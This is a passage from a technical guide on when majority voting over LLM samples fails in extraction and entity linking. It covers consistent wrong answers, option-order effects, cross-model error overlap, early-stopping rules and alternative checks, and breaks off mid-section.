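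For structured outputs, the adjudicator should normally return the number of a sample, and the program should reject any number not on the list. If the adjudicator has to write a new record, the program can check that every value appears in at least one sample and that no sample contradicts the combination. A value that appears in no sample may still be correct, but the program should look for it in the source text before accepting it.

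## When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Suppose a model has to link two mentions, A and B, to database entries, and picks the right entry for each in 40% of samples. For mention A, one wrong entry gets 45% of the samples and another gets 15%. For mention B, six wrong entries get 10% each. A single sample is equally accurate on both mentions, but a vote over enough samples will return the wrong entry for A and the right one for B.

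The wrong samples for A mostly agree with one another, while those for B are scattered. Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong samples for the same input give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if five samples are wrong and four of them agree, the index is $(4 \times 3)/(5 \times 4) = 0.6$. As the number of samples grows, the index approaches the sum of the squared shares of the wrong answers. For mention A, those shares are 45/60 and 15/60, so the index is $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. For mention B, the index is $6 \times (1/6)^2 = 0.167$.

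The table shows how often a vote is right, with ties broken at random.

| | Mention A | Mention B |
|---|---|---|
| Collision index | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| One sample | 40% | 40% |
| Vote over 5 samples | 41% | 60% |
| Vote over 100 samples | 29% | over 99% |
| Vote over 1,000 samples | 4% | over 99% |

The vote on mention A gets worse slowly as samples are added, because 45% and 40% are close. With five samples it is still about as accurate as a single sample, so a small trial might not reveal the problem.

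With enough samples, a vote fails only if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, so it can succeed even when the collision index is high. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 30%, the index is 1, but the right answer still wins. Computing the index requires labelled examples to identify which samples are wrong.

### Errors that every sample repeats

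A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the model gives in every sample. No voting rule can correct it, because the samples contain no other answer.

Tan and colleagues counted these errors in nine open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Moving to a larger model in these families therefore mostly removed errors that voting might have fixed anyway.

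Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends partly on the temperature. Tan and colleagues drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. Suppose a model answers with a single token and, at a temperature of 1, gives a wrong label a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. All 15 samples would then be wrong 3.5% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and all 15 would be wrong 40% of the time. The wrong label is more likely at both temperatures, so raising the temperature would make the samples disagree more without correcting the vote.

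Tan and colleagues also tested whether detectors could recognise these errors. The table gives each detector's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of the samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.63 | 0.82 |
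| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal values | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Across four models and both sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on other errors. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition. When all the samples agree, their entropy is zero, the lowest possible error score. A right answer can then only get the same error score or a higher one, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5 except through small differences between one set of samples and the next.

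The other three detectors don't compare samples, so their lower scores are more informative. They suggest that self-consistent errors also resemble right answers in the model's probabilities and internal values.

### How often a high vote share is wrong

A wrong answer can look reliable even when the samples are not unanimous. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 students collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The students sampled 50 answers to each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions, and in AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

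Ding compared the vote share of the winning answer with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across models, prompts and tests. A higher vote share was therefore weak evidence that the answer was right.

On the science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples for 77% of the students' results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement for 62% of results, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Overall, the larger model was no more accurate than the smaller one.

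The 48% figure comes from a hard test and an older model, which the students had not asked to reason step by step. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known model versions and again found that the larger model's answers agreed more, although its accuracy was the same. A few of the science questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer in the key, which would inflate the error rate.

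Many of the errors did not depend on the wording of one prompt. For 28% of the science questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with at least 80% agreement among the samples. Each question had two or three students on average.

More recent models make fewer errors, but many of the remaining errors are consistent. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, reordering its options or adding irrelevant text, rather than only repeating the prompt. They made three variants of each kind and scored how consistently each model answered the original question and its variants, with 1 meaning that all the answers matched.

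| Consistency score | Share of results | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 89.7% | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 10.3% | 33.7% |

An inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. But consistent answers still accounted for 60% of all errors, because they made up nearly nine out of ten results. In 78% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

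### Losses hidden by average accuracy

Voting can lower accuracy on many inputs while raising overall accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, voting lowered accuracy on more than half of the GPQA Diamond questions for two small models. Yet with 64 samples per question, overall accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama 3 8B.

Voting lowered Qwen's score on a single question by up to 47 percentage points, but a few questions gained as many as 66. Counting the questions that got worse ignores the size of each change, so a fall from 3% to zero counts as much as a fall from 45% to zero, although the smaller fall makes little practical difference.

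Vote shares did not reliably identify the questions where the vote was wrong. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama, it was right only 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when no answer had half the samples (30.4%). Llama's results are less surprising because its accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen's results are better evidence that voting can fail even when a model has some knowledge of the subject.

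A company that links customer records might care about such losses even if the total improves. For instance, voting could improve matching for common names but worsen it for rare ones. The company would need to measure the two groups separately to see this, because average accuracy would hide it.

### Applying this evidence to extraction and linking

Most of this evidence comes from question answering and mathematics, so applying it to extraction and entity linking is an inference. Repeated errors could be less common in extraction because the prompt normally includes the text that contains the fact, whereas a model answering a trivia question has to recall it.

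One of the four test sets in the finance study, FinQA, is closer to extraction because the model must find figures in financial tables and calculate with them. Its errors were the most consistent of the four. Of the 327 errors, 271 (83%) had a consistency score of at least 0.8, compared with 48% of the errors on the first level of an exam for financial analysts. Supplying the source therefore does not prevent repeated errors, although some of the FinQA errors may be in arithmetic rather than reading.

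Entity linking resembles a multiple-choice test, since the model picks from a list. But test writers choose wrong options to be tempting, while a search program may return candidates that are obviously unsuitable. A search for an ambiguous name can also return several entries that are more alike than exam options usually are.

In list extraction, every sample can also omit the same items, and comparing the samples won't reveal the omission. Every item on the merged list can be correct and have a unanimous vote even though half the items that belong there are missing.

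### Reasoning makes errors more alike

Written reasoning makes models more accurate, but Althoubi found that it also makes their remaining errors more likely to coincide. The experiment used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning. Each model uses the same weights in both modes, so differences in size or training cannot explain the result.

Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. The table shows the collision index for Qwen3-8B and the share of problems on which fewer than half of its samples were right. AMC is another mathematics contest, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options on many subjects.

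| Benchmark | Collision index, no reasoning | Collision index, reasoning | Problems at risk, no reasoning | Problems at risk, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and two models. The reasoning mode makes fewer errors, so its index comes from a smaller and harder set of problems, which could explain the increase. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index rose again in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the main evidence is that every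 difference was in the same direction.

Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems at risk from 36.9% to 13.6%. Voting then has fewer hard problems to get wrong, but on those that remain, the wrong answers are more likely to match. In Althoubi's results, these two effects roughly cancelled out, so reasoning hardly changed the fraction of the available improvement that voting achieved on MATH-500.

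The model was considerably more accurate with reasoning, so this is not a reason to turn reasoning off. But a practitioner who adds reasoning to an existing prompt should not assume that voting over the new samples will correct the remaining errors.

The experiment did not establish how much the higher collision index reduced accuracy. Among problems where some but fewer than half of the samples were right, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time for models with reasoning and 14.4% for those without. There were too few such problems to rule out chance as the cause of this difference.

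### Weighting votes by confidence

If wrong samples were less confident than right ones, a program could give them less weight. Althoubi compared seven weighting methods with a plain vote on eight models and five benchmarks, making 280 comparisons. The methods used signals such as token probabilities, the length of the reasoning and the model's judgement of its own answer. None produced a statistically significant improvement.

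One reason is that weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, but this advantage was too small and applied to too few problems to affect the total.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* suggests why token probabilities are a poor way to weight votes. The paper measures how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred its chosen option letter when it wrote its answer. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically favored its letter over the next most likely option by more than 700 million to one. The model's reasoning has apparently settled the answer before it writes the letter, so nearly every sample looks certain.

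The signal was slightly useful for comparing different questions. Over the whole test, 82% of right samples had odds above about 22,000 to one, compared with 76% of wrong samples. But among samples for the same question, there was no detectable difference between right and wrong ones. A weighted vote depends on that difference, because it chooses among answers to one question.

The meaning of a confidence signal can even reverse between modes. When Althoubi trained a program to combine several signals for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer token counted in favour of the answer when the model answered without reasoning, and against it when the model used reasoning. Weights set for one model or mode therefore need testing before they are reused for another.

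### Dependence between samples

Samples can be independent for each input and still make the same errors across a dataset. Suppose half the mentions in a collection are easy, and the model links them correctly in 90% of samples. The other half are hard, and it links them correctly in 30%. Average accuracy is 60%, so if difficulty did not vary, two samples would both be right $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the time. With this mix, they are both right $(0.9^2 + 0.3^2)/2 = 45\%$ of the time.

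More samples give a better estimate of which entry the model prefers for a mention, but they provide no new evidence that the preference is correct.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers such a preference can explain. They used batches of samples for the same question:

1. Set aside one batch in which a wrong answer won.
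2. Use the other batches to estimate how often the model gives the right answer and each wrong answer.
3. Simulate new batches by drawing samples independently at those rates.
4. Compare the winner's average vote share in the real and simulated batches, counting only batches in which a wrong answer won.

If the winning wrong answer averaged 80% of the votes in the real batches and 72% in the simulated ones, the stable preference would account for 90% of the agreement. The table gives the actual ranges. The GPT-4.1 results use Ding's data, while the open-model results use samples the researchers drew themselves from five versions of Qwen and Gemma.

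| Models | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family | 81–93% | 59–78% |
| Open models | 100–101% | 101–106% |

For the open models, independent draws from a fixed preference reproduce nearly all the agreement. The figures slightly above 100% result from estimating each preference with a limited number of samples.

Some of the agreement in the GPT-4.1 results remains unexplained, especially on AIME, which may be due to how the data were collected. Ding's students wrote different prompts, so the model's preference could vary from one student's batch to another's, while the researchers used one fixed prompt for each test with the open models. When the researchers simulated a preference that varied between batches, they got more than enough agreement to match the AIME results. But the model family and the collection method changed together, so it is unclear which caused the difference.

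Samples become more dependent on each other if they share part of their reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) studied systems that interrupt a model's reasoning at intervals, ask for its current answer, and stop when several answers in a row agree. Every answer comes from the same chain of reasoning, so this agreement is not a vote among independent samples.

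With a small DeepSeek model on MATH-500, the first three matching answers were right 50.5% of the time, but when the model finished the same reasoning chains, it was right 90.7% of the time. The early answers also depended on the wording of the request. When Mo and colleagues asked for an answer with two different wordings at the same point in the first tenth of a chain, the answers differed 54% of the time.

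An extraction system can create similar dependence by accident. If it summarises a document once and draws five samples from the summary, an error in the summary affects all five. Writing a separate summary for each sample would let that error vary, though a mistake the model makes in every summary would remain. A shared search result or candidate list creates the same problem, but repeating an ordinary database search doesn't help because it returns the same list.

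### Proposed and demonstrated causes

Saying that a model has a stable preference for a wrong answer doesn't explain where the preference comes from. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from training on example answers, but they tested neither. Ding suggests that later training may concentrate probability on one answer without making it more accurate, but did not test that either.

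In entity linking, a model may tend to link a name to the best-known entity with that name. This could explain Liu and colleagues' "Sago" example, in which the model linked the name to the town instead of the mine disaster when the prompt left out the article. With the article included, the model gave the right answer. One example does not show how often familiarity makes every sample wrong.

The evidence that option order matters is stronger because experimenters have varied the order directly. Ding gave two models 48 science questions in the original order and in two random orders, with 50 samples for each. The same answer won in all three orders for only 35% of questions with GPT-4.1-mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was there, compared with the 25% expected from an even split. Noullet and colleagues found that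 candidate order had comparable effects on small models in entity linking.

Misleading text in the input is a plausible cause of consistent errors, but the finance study does not establish it. Consistent errors were especially common in the tests that added irrelevant text. However, the consistency score included the answer to the original question, which lacked that text. If the model gave the same wrong answer with and without the added text, the text cannot have caused the error. A proper test would count the questions that the model answered correctly in their original form but answered with the same wrong answer in every sample once the text was added.

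Missing information can also lead models to the same wrong answer. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Two of the ten hardest concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and at most one model answered each correctly. Another depended on a court ruling that was too recent to be in the models' training data. Similarly, when the right ESCO entry is missing from a candidate list, the samples can agree only on a wrong entry or on "none".

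The models also tended to avoid answers such as "both" and "none of the above". All 15 missed two questions where one of these was correct, apparently because of a bias toward more concrete options. This is a reason to test how a model handles "none of the above" before relying on a vote to choose it.

Some apparent errors are faults in the answer key. One of the hardest legal questions contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". When all the samples disagree with a reference label, the label is therefore worth checking by hand, as Taranukhin and colleagues found with their mislabelled tweet.

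Althoubi's controlled experiment showed that reasoning makes errors coincide more often, at least in the two Qwen3 models, but it did not explain why. Different chains of reasoning might lead to the same plausible mistake, or an early step might strongly favour one answer. Comparing the wrong chains with one another could help distinguish these explanations.

### Does shuffling the options help?

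Shuffling the options helps when the model favours a position. Suppose it picks the right answer in 40% of samples regardless of the order, and otherwise picks whichever of four options comes first. If a wrong option is always first, that option wins by 60% to 40%. If the program shuffles the options for every sample, the right one comes first a quarter of the time and gets $40 + 60/4 = 55\%$ of the votes, while each wrong option gets 15%.

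Shuffling does nothing if the model prefers the wrong option because of what it says. That option will keep its 60% wherever it appears.

Ding's results suggest that both kinds of preference are common. The winning answer often changed with the order, but for more than half of the questions GPT-4.1 chose the same answer in every order. Ding did not combine the votes from different orders, so the experiment does not measure how well shuffling works as a remedy.

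Accuracy also fell unexpectedly, from 50% in the original order to 29% in the shuffled orders for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. Avoiding option D does not explain the drop, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the original order. The models may have seen the questions in that order during training, or the drop may be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap.

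Whenever either of the two newer models in the finance study was consistently wrong across different orders of the options, it chose the same wrong option each time. Replacing the option letters with other labels gave the same result. Shuffling the options therefore removes one source of error, but an answer that stays the same after shuffling may still be wrong.

The same limit applies to rewording the prompt, since many of GPT-4.1's errors recurred in the work of students who wrote their own prompts. Both methods are still practical because they need little extra computation if a program is already drawing several samples. In entity linking, though, shuffling can lose a useful ranking, as it did for Qwen3-4B.

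### Do other models make the same mistakes?

A second model is useful if it is right where the first one repeatedly fails. In an encouraging result from Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Other studies seem to contradict that result. On the Colombian law questions, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models on 46 science questions and looked at the questions that both models got wrong.

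| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain letters. The result for Opus could still be due to chance, and no comparison includes more than 15 questions.

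Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the studies count different things. Suppose model X makes self-consistent errors on 100 questions. Model Y is right on 70 of them and wrong on 30. On 20 of those 30, Y usually gives the same wrong answer as X, including 10 where it does so in every sample. The overlap is 10% by Tan and colleagues' measure (10 of 100), but 67% if we look only at questions that both models got wrong, as Ding did (20 of 30).

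The first figure is more relevant for choosing a second model to check the first, because it includes the questions the second model gets right. The second figure is more relevant for deciding whether to trust two models that agree. The question format also matters, because two models that are wrong on a four-option question have only three wrong answers to choose from, whereas Tan and colleagues' questions allowed any short answer.

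The 87% figure also lacks a baseline, because Manrique and colleagues do not say how often the models would have chosen the same wrong option by chance, which depends on how many of them failed each question. The figure suggests that the models' errors are related but does not show how strongly.

In the finance study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova calculate that if the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 45 items, even counting inconsistent errors. Some of this overlap must come from differences in difficulty, because both models tend to get hard questions wrong, even if for different reasons. Whatever the cause, the second model helps least on the inputs where the first most needs checking.

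### Voting across models

In the Colombian study, all 15 models got equal votes despite their unequal quality, and the vote was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the vote didn't help because the models' errors were related.

The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the vote scored roughly ten points higher. It beat 11 of the models but lost to the four strongest, at least partly because the weaker ones could outvote them. A vote among those four alone would be a fairer test of whether combining good models helps.

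At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This figure overstates the models' knowledge, though Manrique and colleagues take it as a sign that the group has more knowledge than the vote can recover. With a short list of options, the figure would be high even if every model guessed at random. For 15 models and four options, it would be $1 - 0.75^{15}$, or 98.7%.

Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee different errors. When Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same options, the strongest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.AI formed one group. Claude Opus agreed more with Gemini than with Claude Sonnet. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, since two accurate models agree whenever both are right.

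A system can use the second model to check the first model's answer instead of giving the second model a vote. Tan and colleagues fed each answer to a second model and trained a small classifier on that model's internal values. They combined its score with that of a similar classifier for the original model. This raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

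The choice of second model mattered. The table shows the results for answers from Qwen2.5-7B. On these answers, a classifier using only that model's own internal values had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Same family | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | yes | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | no | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | yes | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 0.879 |

Changing the model family added about 0.01, while moving to a much larger model added more than 0.03. With Llama 3.1 70B, the second model's classifier reached 0.874 without using the first model. Most of the benefit therefore came from using a stronger model, which could instead do the original task itself. One possible reason to have it only read the answers is that reading a short answer once takes much less computation than writing several samples. The method also needs labelled answers for training and access to the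 second model's internal values, so it can't be used with services that return only text.

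## Testing whether merging helps and acting on disagreement

Published gains are a poor guide to how merging will perform on a particular task, because the result depends on how often the model is wrong there and how often its wrong answers match. A test on a few hundred labelled inputs is more informative:

1. Choose inputs at random from the real workload and have a person label them without seeing the model's answers.
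2. Get the greedy answer to each input, then draw ten samples. Store everything, including invalid outputs.
3. Use half of the inputs to choose the matching rule, the number of samples and the voting threshold. Measure the result on the other half.
4. On the same inputs, test other ways to spend the same amount of computation.
5. Read every decision that merging changed.

Replacing the person in the first step with a language model is risky. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, had GPT-4.1 judge answers in a single call. The model approved 38% to 94% of the wrong answers, depending on the task and which model wrote them. For GPT-4.1's own answers, the approval rate exceeded the true accuracy by 5 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and 27 on programming.

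### Other uses of the same budget

A method that calls a model seven times should do better than one that calls it once, so the fair comparison is with another method that makes seven calls. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) uses voting as this baseline. It plots voting's accuracy against the compute used and counts another method as worthwhile only if it lands above that curve. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, and a related method called Reflexion both failed this test with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

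Voting also needs to be compared with other ways of spending the same budget. If a stronger model costs five times as much per call, asking it once costs the same as a five-sample vote. Longer candidate descriptions or a second prompt may be a better use of the tokens than extra samples.

Merging may add little when the model is already capable. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that merging raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on competition mathematics from 98% to 99.2% with three samples and to 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost. On 250 questions that combine facts from several documents, merging 20 samples raised the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 points, or one question. Flash-Lite's accuracy in mathematics fell slightly beyond 15 samples, perhaps because Loo used a model to merge the answers and the merging prompt was long.

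### Sorting the changed decisions

Suppose a program links 300 labelled mentions, and the merged answer differs from the greedy one for 30 of them.

| Greedy answer | Merged answer | Mentions | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Right | 9 | +9 |
| Invalid | Wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong choice | Right | 8 | +8 |
| Wrong choice | Different wrong choice | 4 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | −6 |

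Merging adds a net 11 right answers, a gain of 3.7 percentage points. But nine of the improvements came from repairing invalid output, which a program could do with less compute by asking again. Where the greedy answer was valid, voting corrected eight wrong choices and overturned six right ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 79% of the time, so this test gives almost no evidence that voting chooses better among valid answers.

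For extracted lists, the table needs rows for invented items removed, true items added and true items lost. It should also show precision and recall separately, because F1 can rise when precision falls sharply, as it did for one model in the VirtualHome tests.

### Accuracy at each vote share

Suppose that a system links 1,000 labelled mentions by voting, with these results:

| Agreement among samples | Links | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
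|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 600 | 552 | 48 | 92% |
| Strong | 250 | 175 | 75 | 70% |
| Weak | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 787 | 213 | 78.7% |

If the system returns only unanimous links, precision rises from 78.7% to 92%, but the system keeps only 70% of the correct links (552 of 787). If it also returns links with strong agreement, precision is 85.5% and it keeps 92% of the correct links.

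The 48 unanimous errors, 23% of the 213 total, remain under either rule. No vote threshold can remove them without rejecting every link.

Each level of agreement needs enough labels of its own. The margin of error on the 92% is about two points with 600 unanimous links, but it would be seven or eight with 50. Mouzouni therefore reports a lower bound next to each estimate of how often the most common answer is right. With 82 to 500 labelled items, the bounds were 1.5 to 8.5 points below the estimates.

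### Choosing the number of samples

The ten stored samples can be used to simulate smaller votes. A program can repeatedly pick three at random, take the vote and average the accuracy, then do the same for five and seven. The best number of samples is usually where accuracy levels off, which for LELA was at three.

Ranking inputs by uncertainty so that a person can review the most uncertain ones may take more samples than finding the answer with the most agreement. Bono, Belotti and Palmonari (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, measured how well the ranking from a few samples matched the ranking from ten. With TableLlama, a model trained to work with tables, the rank correlation was 0.65 for two samples and 0.89 for five. The smaller sets were part of the ten, so these correlations are higher than they would be with fresh samples.

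Bono and colleagues tried sampling temperatures from 0 to 2 on 200 mentions and got the most useful rankings from moderate values. They used 1.0 in their other experiments.

### When to stop early

A program can stop sampling once the remaining votes cannot change the winner. *EMS* (2026) applies this rule to votes among several models. If the budget is $N$ votes and the two leading answers have $v_1$ and $v_2$ after $t$ votes, the program can stop when

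$$v_1 - v_2 > N - t$$

With a budget of five calls, the vote stops after three matching answers. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and a second answer otherwise, the vote takes 3.3 calls on average and always returns the same winner as it would after all five.

Other rules save more calls but can change the result. Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 method that *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) builds on, estimates the probability that the leading answer would stay ahead of the runner-up if sampling went on forever. It treats every split between the two as equally likely beforehand, so the leading answer's true share has a Beta($v_1+1$, $v_2+1$) distribution, and computes the probability that this share exceeds one half. After three matching answers the probability is 0.94, and after four it is 0.97. With a threshold of 0.95, the program stops after four matching answers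 but needs at least seven samples if one answer differs. According to Loo, the original study reported up to 7.9 times fewer samples, with less than 0.1% loss in accuracy.

*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews further ways to decide how many samples to draw. One rule stops sampling when several consecutive samples agree. Another method shares one budget across a batch, so that uncertain inputs get more samples.

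Close votes take many samples to settle. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites theoretical work in which the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two leading answers, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. For methods that can verify an answer, halving the gap only roughly doubles the number.

A program can also decline to answer when the vote is close. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that stops sampling early when one answer is clearly ahead and declines to answer when the budget looks too small to find a winner. On 80 grade-school mathematics problems, with a limit of 16 samples, a small Qwen model using this rule answered 65 problems (81.2%) and got 61 of those right (93.8%). It used 6.2 samples on average. A full vote answered all 80 problems and got 71 right (88.8%). Compared with the full vote, the rule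 gave about five fewer wrong answers and about ten fewer right ones.

These savings come without a strict statistical guarantee. Mouzouni derived a rule that limits the chance of stopping on the wrong leader to 5%, however many times the program checks. The rule needs at least 53 samples, even if they all agree. Such a guarantee covers only which answer the model is most likely to give, so an error the model makes consistently passes as easily as a correct answer.

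Early stopping also changes what a vote share means. An answer with three votes out of three when sampling stops might have finished with three out of five. A practitioner should therefore use the same stopping rule on the labelled inputs as in production, or the accuracy measured at each vote share will not apply there.

### Checks that do not count votes

Other checks can catch some of the errors that voting misses, but each has its own limits.

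| Check | Invalid output | Unsupported output | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | Prevents it | No | No |
| Looking up an identifier in the database | Catches it | No | No |
| Searching the source for a quotation | No | Catches invented quotations | No |
| Uncertainty estimate from one answer | Not tested | Not tested | Catches some that vary between samples |
| Contradictions between related decisions | No | No | Catches some |

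### Constrained decoding

When the format is a short list of candidates, blocking invalid tokens can improve accuracy, as it did for the entity-linking system AGNUS. Results for records are less consistent.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave simple puzzles to three models with fewer than two billion parameters and compared only asking for a record's format in the prompt with enforcing it. In a second test, one of the models turned meeting requests into calendar entries. The table adds results from Singh and colleagues, who extracted records from 115 meeting transcripts, and from *ExtractBench*, which covers 210 complex extractions. The figures are percentages. "Right" means a correct answer or calendar entry for Ray, a correct field for Singh and colleagues, and a pass by the best model for *ExtractBench*.

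| Test | Valid, prompt only | Valid, enforced | Right, prompt only | Right, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles (Ray) | 61.5 | 100.0 | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Calendar entries (Ray) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.5 | 48.0 |
| Transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Singh and colleagues) | 86.0 | 95.6 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| Transcripts, GPT-5.4 (Singh and colleagues) | 86.9 | 80.8 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Complex extractions (*ExtractBench*) | 51 | 37 | 6.9 | 5.5 |

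On the puzzles, valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. In the calendar test, nearly all the failures were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, which a calendar program would accept.

Enforcing a format can reduce validity, because providers support only some of the features that a complex format may use and can reject the rest. But *Lot Machine* (2026), a study of auction catalogues, found that enforcement gave a small improvement for most models. Compressed models running on local computers produced no valid records without it.

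Ray recommends letting the model solve the task freely and applying the format afterwards. In the calendar test, this kept accuracy at 91.5%, but only because a program reformatted answers that were already valid. When to apply the format matters little if the model is large and the format is simple, but it needs testing, mainly for accuracy, if the model is small or the format is complex.

### Checking identifiers and quotations

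Looking up an identifier in the database shows whether it exists, and searching the document shows whether a quoted span occurs there. Both checks are exact and take almost no compute, so they should run before any vote.

These checks miss most wrong choices. A code can be real but stand for the wrong disease, as happened in the clinical-note study. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a text search would have caught every invented name, but none of the more common errors in which GPT-3.5 gave a real name the wrong type.

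### Uncertainty from a single answer

Bono and colleagues tried to predict how much ten samples would disagree by looking at only one of them. Their task was to link table cells to Wikidata, a public database, usually with at least 45 candidates per cell. They drew ten answers to each prompt and calculated the entropy of those answers. They then trained a small statistical model to predict that entropy from the token probabilities in a single answer. The training required no human labels, and 10% to 20% of the 2,000 cells were enough.

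For the two most accurate language models, the predictions identified low-accuracy cells nearly as well as ten samples did. For the other three, ten samples worked better. The predictions consistently outperformed perplexity, a standard score based on the average probability of the answer's tokens.

Like voting, the method misses errors on which the answers agree, because it learns to predict disagreement rather than error. The table shows the percentage of cells for each outcome of the ten answers.

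| Model | Always right | Sometimes right | Always wrong, answers vary | Always wrong, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableLlama | 79 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67 | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 43 | 15 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 40 | 36 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 67 | 17 | 1 |

No uncertainty threshold can single out the errors in the last column. In a table of ethnic groups, for example, all ten answers wrongly linked "Bilen" to the Bilen people, apparently because the cell named the language. The predicted uncertainty was 0.04, close to the true value of zero.

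Another check that takes little compute is to ask a model whether its own answer is right. Cherif found that, with small models, this detected errors slightly better than agreement among samples did, but its AUROC was only 0.688.

### Inconsistent triangles

Errors that every sample repeats can still contradict one another. Okayama, Ito and Morishima (2026), in *Learning from unknown-unknowns*, used such contradictions in entity matching, which means deciding whether two records describe the same thing. If a model matches record A to B and B to C but not A to C, at least one of those decisions must be wrong, however confident the model was.

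The method scores each triangle of records using the model's stated match probabilities:

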